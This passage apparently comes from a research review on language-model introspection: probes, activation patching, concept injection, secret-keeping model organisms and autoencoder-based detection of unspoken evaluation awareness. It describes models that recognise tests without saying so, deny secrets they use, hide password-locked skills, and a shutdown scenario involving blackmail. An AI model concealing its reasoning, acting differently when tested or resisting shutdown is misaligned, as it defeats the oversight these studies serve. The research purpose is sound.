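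Training on accurate reports also had different effects in the two studies. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, which taught them to predict that behavior. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new reports partly described the earlier model. The improvement also did not transfer broadly. Plunkett and colleagues' models, by contrast, became more accurate about agents that had not appeared in the training reports. This transfer covered a narrower range, because every test asked for five weights for a choice between two products or similar options. Since training can change the behavior being reported, anyone who trains a model to report its weights should measure those weights again afterwards.

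Specific questions usually predict a model's behavior better than broad ones. Kocielnik and colleagues compared questions about the Big Five personality traits with questions about the behavior being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in three tasks, while the correlation for personality traits was at most 0.07. People show a similar difference. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, however, only the questions about honesty kept most of their predictive power, which fell from 0.67 to 0.53, and only 2 of the 11 models still predicted their own behavior overall. In a fourth task, a test of implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more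 stereotyped answers.

How much a positive correlation shows depends on the baseline. Plunkett and colleagues' 0.54 is well above the original model's 0.10. Their figure of 0.71 for native preferences is higher but has no such comparison, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that another model's guess might have come close. An auditor who only needs an accurate weight might accept a report that another model could have written. But a generic report is likely to miss whatever is unusual about the model, such as an undisclosed preference for one religion.

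## Locating where information is lost inside the model

When a model's answer or stated reason leaves out a relevant cue, the model may never have represented the cue, or it may have represented it and failed to use it. The Plymouth researchers couldn't tell these failures apart because they saw only the cues and the doctors' answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can record any internal state, replace it and rerun the same case. This lets them separately test representation and readout, the two steps on the judge's side of the lens model.

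A prompt passes through several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every token. A state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the state of the last token. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the tokens that follow the text. Researchers can therefore compare the states of two versions of a model, layer by layer and token by token, to find where they start to differ.

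### Judging who wrote a text

In the November 2026 study of human- and AI-written German texts, Laubrock applied this method to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The human texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, and each set had AI-written counterparts. The students had not published their messages, and the newspaper articles were apparently not available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have seen either in training.

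| Sensitivity (d′) | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of the base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of the post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

A probe with a d′ of 1.35 gives the AI text the higher score in 83 percent of pairs, and one with a d′ of 3.70 does so in more than 99 percent. Most of the models' own answers were near or below chance. Qwen3 8B had the lowest d′ in the table, −1.01, and gave the AI text the higher score in about 24 percent of pairs.

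Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, the post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95 percent interval −0.56 to −0.11). A drop of that size would take a model from chance, where it ranks the AI text higher in 50 percent of pairs, to about 41 percent. Two families barely changed, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. The average decline is therefore fairly reliable, but it is a poor guide to how any one model will change. Where developers had released versions from each stage of post-training, the drop usually came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

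### Why bias can't explain answers below chance

Reluctance to answer "AI" lowers a model's score for every text. Suppose the model's log-odds for "AI" are −1.0 for a human text and −1.4 for an AI text. Removing the reluctance might add 2 to both scores, giving 1.0 and 0.6, but the human text would still score higher. No cutoff can classify both texts correctly, so the explanation for the failure of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model doesn't work here.

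In 23 of 36 conditions, the models would have given the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts, so a d′ below zero doesn't mean that they wrote many wrong answers. The reversed order was visible only in the log-odds.

Laubrock also biased the models by telling them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts in the study were AI-written. Whenever the criterion changed, it moved toward "AI" at the higher stated share, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. When the stated share rose from 20 to 80 percent, an ideal judge would raise the log-odds that each text was AI-written by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised them by 6 to 51 percent of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the post-trained models' increase came from their log-odds being more extreme in general.

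### Cues weighted against their validity

For the chat messages, Laubrock related 34 properties of the text to the true author and to the models' answers. In the lens model equation, G measures how well the judge's weights match the facts. After fine-tuning, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four of the models, so they used these properties roughly backwards. They treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in these chats used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

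The answers may reflect an outdated stereotype. Earlier AI assistants wrote formally, and many texts about AI describe them that way, but a current model imitating a group chat does not write formally. The data can't confirm this explanation, and OLMo 2 weighted the same properties in the opposite direction (G of 0.37). Many of the properties are also correlated, so the analysis shows which ones the answers followed but not which ones caused the answers.

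Correct examples should help if the models have a wrong idea of AI writing. Placing 16 labeled texts in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats. Even with the examples, though, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in all five comparisons, so a wrong idea that examples can correct is only part of the problem.

Valid cues also differed between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order (median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models). A model that applied one fixed rule to every text could therefore do well on one set and worse than chance on another, without misreading any general representation of authorship.

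### Exchanging layers and internal states

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers can combine the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other. This is called model stitching. Activation patching is more selective, because it exchanges only the internal states at chosen tokens and one layer. Laubrock used both methods on two models. The results for Apertus, which has 32 layers, are for the textbook summaries:

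| Taken from the other version | Fine-tuned model (d′ alone: −0.04) | Base model (d′ alone: 0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| The first 8 layers | 0.59 | −0.50 |
| The states of the text, at layer 16 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The states after the text, at layer 16 | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Putting eight early layers from the base model into the fine-tuned model was enough to restore its sensitivity, and putting eight from the fine-tuned model into the base model was enough to destroy the base model's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the last step before the answer. By the middle of the network, exchanging the states of the text between the two models made almost no difference, while exchanging the states of the tokens after it transferred the whole effect. At that depth, the models differed in what information from the text had reached the question and the prompt for the answer.

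In OLMo 2, the states of the text didn't transfer the difference at any layer. In Apertus, they carried roughly a quarter to a half of it in several layers below the middle, so fine-tuning had changed the representation of the text in those layers too. Some combined models also scored outside the range of the two originals, as with the −0.50 in the table. Stitching can therefore show which layers carry the difference, but not that those layers compute it.

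### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but several of the models didn't use this information in their answers. Apertus ranked the statements backwards, with a d′ of −0.88, and OLMo 2 scored only 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning raised Apertus to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed, and OLMo 2 to 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already had perfect scores.

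Laubrock trained a second probe on statements without a negation and applied it to the negated ones, where it gave reversed results in both faulty base models. The models seem to have strongly represented whether the city and country belong together, and they may have answered wrongly because they relied on this and did not account for the "not".

Fine-tuning repaired the two models in different places. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 percent of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use a better representation. In Apertus, the same exchange never transferred more than 23 percent, but copying the states after the statement transferred 96 percent at layer 10. Two models can thus show the same improvement even though fine-tuning mainly changed what one represents and how the other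 reads out its representations.

### Teaching a model to misread

The fine-tuning data may explain why training helped one judgment and harmed the other. A search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another.

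| d′ of the answers | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels made the model much better at identifying who wrote three kinds of text, but worse than chance on the fourth, chats. Probes could still detect who wrote the chats about as well as before, so the information was not lost. The model had learned to apply the cues of AI-written news to chats, where they are misleading. Its answers to individual chats correlated 0.68 with the scores of a news probe from the base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Training an AI critic on labeled flaws could cause the same problem if the labels come from one kind of document and the critic reviews another.

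Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone left the answers close to those of the base model, possibly because the experiment used only about 2 percent of the original data and a lighter form of training. The experiment therefore doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 model.

### How far the authorship results reach

Simple word counts detected AI writing as well as the probes did, or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. A probe of the models' input, before any layer had processed it, reached 1.48. The models therefore failed to use ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, and there is little evidence that they detected anything deeper. The negated statements are better evidence that a model can compute something and not use it, since counting words can't reveal whether Bokaro is in China.

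Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests, because the texts are private or under copyright, but they can rerun the main tests on negated statements from public data. The models are also small. In a pilot with four commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each identified at most 14 percent of the chat messages they had written themselves, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the AI messages above the human ones 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Its main problem seems to have been too high a cutoff, which is much easier to correct than a reversed ranking.

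### Injecting a concept into a model

In the authorship study, researchers had to establish what the models represented before they could ask whether the answers used it. Another approach is to put something into the model's internal states and ask whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic. (The work first appeared in October 2025.)

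To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. The difference is a vector that can be added to the activations in any other conversation. In the test conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Without the requirement on order, the model could have noticed itself writing about bread and inferred that bread had been injected.

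Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable layer and strength, and it reported no injection in 100 trials without one. After an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced the model's words even though the model did not report detecting it, much as a hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in it.

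An injection might also just make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. In another test, the model could usually copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected over the same words, so it was not simply mistaking the injection for text.

### Noticing a change without naming it

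Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. They argue that the models could tell that something was unusual but not what it was. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas a model with partial access to the content should have made guesses that resembled the injected concept.

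Further tests separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the experimenters set the model's earlier reply to the concept word, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection had been in a later layer. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses the concept, and that it guesses right mainly when the continuing injection pushes it toward the word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may be aware that something affected them but make up what it was.

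Models can detect a disturbance that contains no concept to name. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) used random disturbances of this kind. At the highest level of noise, most of the models reported a disturbance at least 95.9 percent of the time. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one in more than 12.6 percent of trials.

The yes answers need checking, though. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, an injection made Qwen say yes about as often when asked whether another model had received one as when asked about itself. They then focused on layers where Qwen rarely said yes about another model. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often when asked about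 its own injection, so Lederman and Mahowald still accept that the models detect injections. But a test with only simple factual questions would have missed most of this bias toward saying yes.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that some information about an injected concept may reach the model's answers. They injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and measured how much its choice revealed about which one. The choice revealed 0.61 bits, or 1.05 with a more encouraging prompt, of the about 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the test doesn't separate recognizing a concept from being more likely to say its name.

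Both teams also found that information was lost between the model's internal representation and its answer. They converted the states of intermediate layers into token probabilities, as if those layers were the last. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers reduced it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the signal weakened in the later layers. Their model reported 0.3 percent of injections by default and 39.9 percent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms increased only slightly.

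### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test must meet two conditions to show introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't account for. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing was altered". Dependence on internal states isn't enough, because every answer a model gives depends on them. For example, a model that classifies a review as positive uses its representation of the review without describing that representation.

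Some experiments do not establish privileged access. In one earlier study, researchers divided sentences into two classes according to a model's internal states and had the model learn the classes from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained only on the input, before the model had processed it, predicted the classes at least as well as the model did. The model could therefore have succeeded by noticing ordinary properties of the sentences.

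Injection experiments meet the condition of privileged access by design, because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial. They injected nothing in these trials, and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often called these prompts injections too. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't reliably tell it apart from injection.

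The authors conclude that this evidence is insufficient to show introspection, but they don't claim that models can't introspect. They also admit that passing their test wouldn't prove second-order computation. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever activations are unusually large could detect injections well without representing anything about the model's own processing. In principle, a real monitor might also identify the content of a thought without identifying its source.

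The same conditions apply to the instilled preferences that Plunkett and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues call that study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but an outsider could estimate the preference weights by watching many of the model's choices. It is also unclear whether the study meets the second-order condition, because the model might have recalled stored facts about its preferences.

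### Replies from inside the network

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and isn't just the injected concept showing up in the model's words. Their disagreement with Singh and colleagues, who require more, is partly about definitions. But Zou and Sun's experiment also answers some of the practical objections.

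Researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model which token had changed. Three models identified the right token in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this result. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept word into the prompt instead of injecting it, so an odd word in the text was not enough. Injecting random vectors of the same size didn't work either, which suggests the models weren't relying only on the size of the disturbance.

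Patching then revealed two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and the later "router" heads helped determine which token it named. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore answer "none" while containing information about where the change occurred.

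*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features respond to an injection and suppress others that produce the default answer "No". Detection depended on layers about 70 percent of the way through the model, while naming the concept depended on later, largely different layers. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities. Injections in opposite directions could both trigger detection, so the model wasn't just responding to vectors that encourage "yes". Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step toward the evidence they want, but a circuit can detect disturbances without representing them as disturbances of the model's own processing.

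Success at locating an injected disturbance does not show that a model can explain its ordinary decisions. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and compared how often a probe and OLMo 3 32B itself identified it at different stages of training. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1 percent). In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1 and 89.6 percent. The information was therefore available long before the model learned to report it. However, probes beat chance even in networks with random weights, so the disturbance is unusually easy to detect, perhaps much easier than the cues behind an ordinary decision.

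*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also take part in reporting signals that arise within the model, which is some evidence that the two processes are connected. But the results of injection tests depend heavily on where researchers intervene. When Rubin and colleagues moved the disturbance from the first layer of the finished model to the seventh, at the same relative strength, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report the disturbance at all.

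## Telling inability from unwillingness

A model that leaves a cue out of its explanation may be unable to describe it or unwilling to, and the omission looks the same either way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 about an interaction afterwards, the model identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being in a test 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Counting only the spontaneous mentions would have suggested that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

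Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaved well only in tests would still pass them. But the institute's question can't establish why a model didn't mention the test before being asked. The model may have worked out that the conversation was a test only when asked, or it may have noticed at once and seen no reason to mention it.

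### Four tests

| Test | If accurate reports appear | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Change the incentive or the audience | The model had the words, and something in the earlier situation suppressed them | The model may lack the words, or the new incentive may be too weak |
| Ask a more specific question | The first question was too broad, or the model saw no reason to volunteer the cue | The information may not reach the answer, or the model may still be withholding it |
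| Offer candidate reasons | The model can recognize its cue, even if it couldn't or wouldn't name it | The model may not connect the description with what it used, or may avoid the right option |
| Train briefly on accurate reports about other cues | The model already had most of what it needed | The model may have no usable access to the cue, or may need more training |

The first test works only if detection stays the same. A new prompt may change what a model notices as well as what it reports, so researchers need to measure detection under both conditions. Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer is one simple way to test a change of audience. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, usually mentioned Young's hints in its reasoning but never in its answers, so it was clearly able to describe them.

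Specific questions prompt false reports, as Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment showed. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and researchers have found 100 cases in which the applicant's religion changed the decision and 100 in which it had no effect. They first ask the model why it made each decision, then ask directly about religion.

| | Reports religion when it mattered | Reports religion when it didn't | d′ |
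|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.36 |
| Direct question | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.40 |

The direct question more than quadruples the number of correct reports, but only because it makes the model more likely to say yes in both groups of cases. The model's answers barely distinguish the two groups with either question. If the false reports had risen to 6 instead of 30, d′ would be 1.43, and the direct question would have drawn out information missing from the first answers.

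A list of candidate reasons should include decoys that sound as plausible as the real one. With four options, guessing would be right about 25 times in 100. If a model chose its real cue only 5 times in 100, that could mean it used information about the cue to avoid the right answer, but it wouldn't prove concealment. The decoys may sound better than the real cue, which researchers can check by giving the same list to models that don't use the cue. A model can also draw the opposite conclusion from the one its information supports, as Laubrock's models did with AI-written texts.

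For the training test, researchers should teach the model to report some cues and then test it on others. Otherwise it could just learn the right answers. Plunkett and colleagues did this with invented preferences, and training improved the models' reports even on preferences it had not covered. Enough training could teach any model to produce plausible reports, so how quickly they appear is informative only in comparison with a model that never used the cue. Even a fast improvement doesn't show that the model had been unwilling, because the training may have taught it how to use the rating scale.

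A model could fail all four tests because it is determined to withhold its reasons or because it has no access to them. Failing a test is therefore strong evidence of inability only if that test has worked on models known to be withholding something.

### The bogus pipeline

Social psychologists have long given people more reason to be honest by convincing them that a machine could read their feelings. *The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) starts from the premise that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine".

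In two experiments by Sigall and Richard Page, subjects filled in a short questionnaire, and an accomplice secretly copied their answers. The experimenter then attached electrodes to their forearms and told them the machine picked up tiny muscle movements that revealed their first, undistorted reaction. He read the questionnaire aloud while the hidden accomplice made the machine's needle match each answer. Finally, the experimenter covered the dial, asked new questions, and had the subjects predict what the machine would show.

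In one experiment, 60 white men judged how characteristic various traits were of Americans or of Black people, on a scale from −3 to 3. Half gave ordinary ratings, and half predicted a machine's reading.

| Trait and group | Ordinary rating | Predicted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: Americans | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Honest: Black people | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy: Americans | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy: Black people | −0.73 | 0.60 |

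People's descriptions of Americans became more favorable with the machine, so it did not just make people more negative. In the other experiment, women judged a man who had just been rude to a stranger on the telephone. On average, they reported liking him in ordinary ratings but disliking him when predicting the machine's reading.

Jones and Sigall consider several explanations for this result. People may have lied in the ordinary ratings and told the truth to the machine. They may have been unsure of their feelings and erred toward admitting prejudice, since it is less embarrassing to admit to prejudice and turn out tolerant than the reverse. Or the machine may have led them to focus on their gut feelings. In that case both answers could be honest, and some subjects may have predicted a prejudiced reading because they had heard that everyone is prejudiced deep down. Jones and Sigall also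 note that asking people to be completely candid might have had a similar effect.

The effect is reliable. *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people gave answers consistent with less concern for how others saw them. The effect was larger when people had to guess the machine's output, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because guessing the output is a different task from stating an opinion.

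Researchers could tell a language model that they can read its internal states and then ask for its reasons. Unlike the claim made about the 1971 machine, this one could be partly true. But the same alternative explanations would apply. A model might infer that the researchers expect a hidden bias and confess to one it doesn't have. The researchers would therefore have to tell models without the bias the same thing and count the false confessions. The announcement would also reveal that the conversation is a test, which could change the model's behavior.

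### Models that keep a known secret

With ordinary models, researchers rarely know what a full report would contain. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, solved this by training models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, but refused to reveal it. The third gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) while claiming to know nothing about the user's gender. Separate tasks confirmed that all three used their secrets.

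A smaller AI model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret with help from various techniques. The most effective ones started the secret-keeping model's reply for it or had it continue the user's side of the conversation. With these, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though it had five guesses at the instruction and a 50 percent chance of guessing the gender by luck. These two models could state their secrets, and their denials depended on being in the situation where they had been trained to deny.

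The same techniques were much less effective for the secret word. A researcher who didn't know how the model had been trained might have concluded that it couldn't name the word. But its hints showed that it was using the word, and the auditor did notably better when it also asked for the word in another language. Training had strongly suppressed the English word in particular. Researchers can expose this kind of false negative only by testing a model whose secret they already know.

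Techniques that read the models' internal states also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which may leave little to read. Finding nothing during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

Models with planted secrets can also make a technique look too good. In an earlier version of the study, two of the models were trained only on material related to their secret. This biased their internal states toward the secret, so the internal techniques worked unrealistically well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. But each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and they expect that secrets developed over longer training could be more spread out and harder to find. *The Elicitation Game* takes the same approach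 to hidden skills, using models that reveal them when given a password.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that translates a model's internal states into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same model:

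1. The target model reads or writes a text as usual. The researchers record its activation at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and teaches the reconstructor to get closer. Nobody has to know what the activation means. The verbalizer would write nonsense at first, so the researchers started by training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of texts. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training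 on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But many details were false. For example, a description of a couplet about a carrot quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were right more often than claims that didn't.

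One experiment tested whether a description captured something that affected the model's behavior. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The result is good evidence that the descriptions identified a real influence, although the original behavior was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

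#### Signs of unspoken test awareness

To look for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. An AI grader marked a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

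Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16 percent in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though the model never mentioned a test. In conversations with real users, the rate was under 1 percent. Ten of 16 evaluations had a rate above 5 percent, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

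A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is marked, so the percentages are not degrees of belief. If each description had an independent 0.6 percent chance of being marked, 26 percent of responses would count as aware. Similarly, a rate of 1 percent corresponds to one marked description in about 5,000. The difference between tests and real use is large by either measure, but the absolute figures depend on the arbitrary choice of 50.

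The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model actually believes. They instead tested whether their measure changed in the way a belief should:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was higher on many tests than in real use. Among 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, it marked two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers pushed the model's activations toward or away from a state associated with being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose with the first push and fell with the second.
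- **More realistic prompts.** Another Claude model rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the range of chance.

These checks support comparisons between conditions but don't show how many cases the method misses. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it mentioned its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens near that passage showed no awareness.

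Asking the model afterwards would take far fewer resources, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on it because the model could reach a conclusion it hadn't reached while responding, and it might not answer honestly. The question itself can also act as a cue. Related tools that answer questions about activations sometimes invented answers based on the question, whereas a verbalizer that isn't given a question has none to elaborate on.

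The verbalizer is a retrained copy of the model, so its descriptions show that a closely related network can put the information into words, but not that Claude was withholding it. One description counted as showing awareness noted only that the task was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model that recognizes a benchmark while fixing a bug may have no reason to mention it and no intent to hide it. The verbalizer may also be unable to express some information, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, in which case finding no sign of it in the descriptions would prove little.

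#### Figures for later models

Anthropic has continued to report such measurements in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it classified individual turns of test conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card's results, reports that 6.5 percent of turns showed internal signs that the model was aware of a test but no mention of one, 0.8 percent had a mention without clear internal signs, and 0.3 percent had both. Most of the detected awareness was therefore unspoken. But the internal method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model mentioned a test, so it probably missed many silent cases too.

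More recent cards use a stricter measure. An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 32 percent of transcripts for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, 35 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These figures include awareness that the model put into words, so they are not comparable with the 26 and 16 percent. cheema objects that the latest card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

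Newer models don't always voice less awareness. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

### A model that marks tests with a symbol

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to be able to check, case by case, whether a model recognized that it was being tested. In November 2026, they described a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds the symbol § to its answer when it recognizes a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about the X100 series, a fictional family of models that behave this way. The model learned the rule but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. They then trained it to prefer edited versions of its reasoning that mentioned neither the test nor the symbol.

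| Share of answers with the symbol | Told only that it is an X100 model | Also told that this is a test | Also told that this is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

One sentence in the instructions could almost eliminate the symbol, so it doesn't depend only on the question's format. But the model mostly recognizes exam-like questions. It tended to add the symbol to prompts that the original Qwen model had said looked like test questions (a correlation of 0.42), but not to prompts where the original had said that someone seemed to be testing its behavior (−0.09). After training, the model still said that MMLU questions were test questions 17 percent of the time, about half as often as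 the original.

When asked about the behavior directly, the model gave answers that showed it could describe the rule. The second stage of training is why it doesn't mention the rule during ordinary tasks.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal states before it appeared. They used ten probes, 22 versions of a method that converts activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, across four sets of prompts, and on one set none did clearly better than guessing. Some of the high scores are weak evidence, because on BBH the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol almost perfectly.

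Some of these failures may have come from reading the states too early, before the model had recognized the test. The researchers also built all the methods on the original model, and the training may have changed how the model represents tests. They did not try natural language autoencoders, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's. But the results do show that a method can look reasonable and still fail when checked against a known answer.

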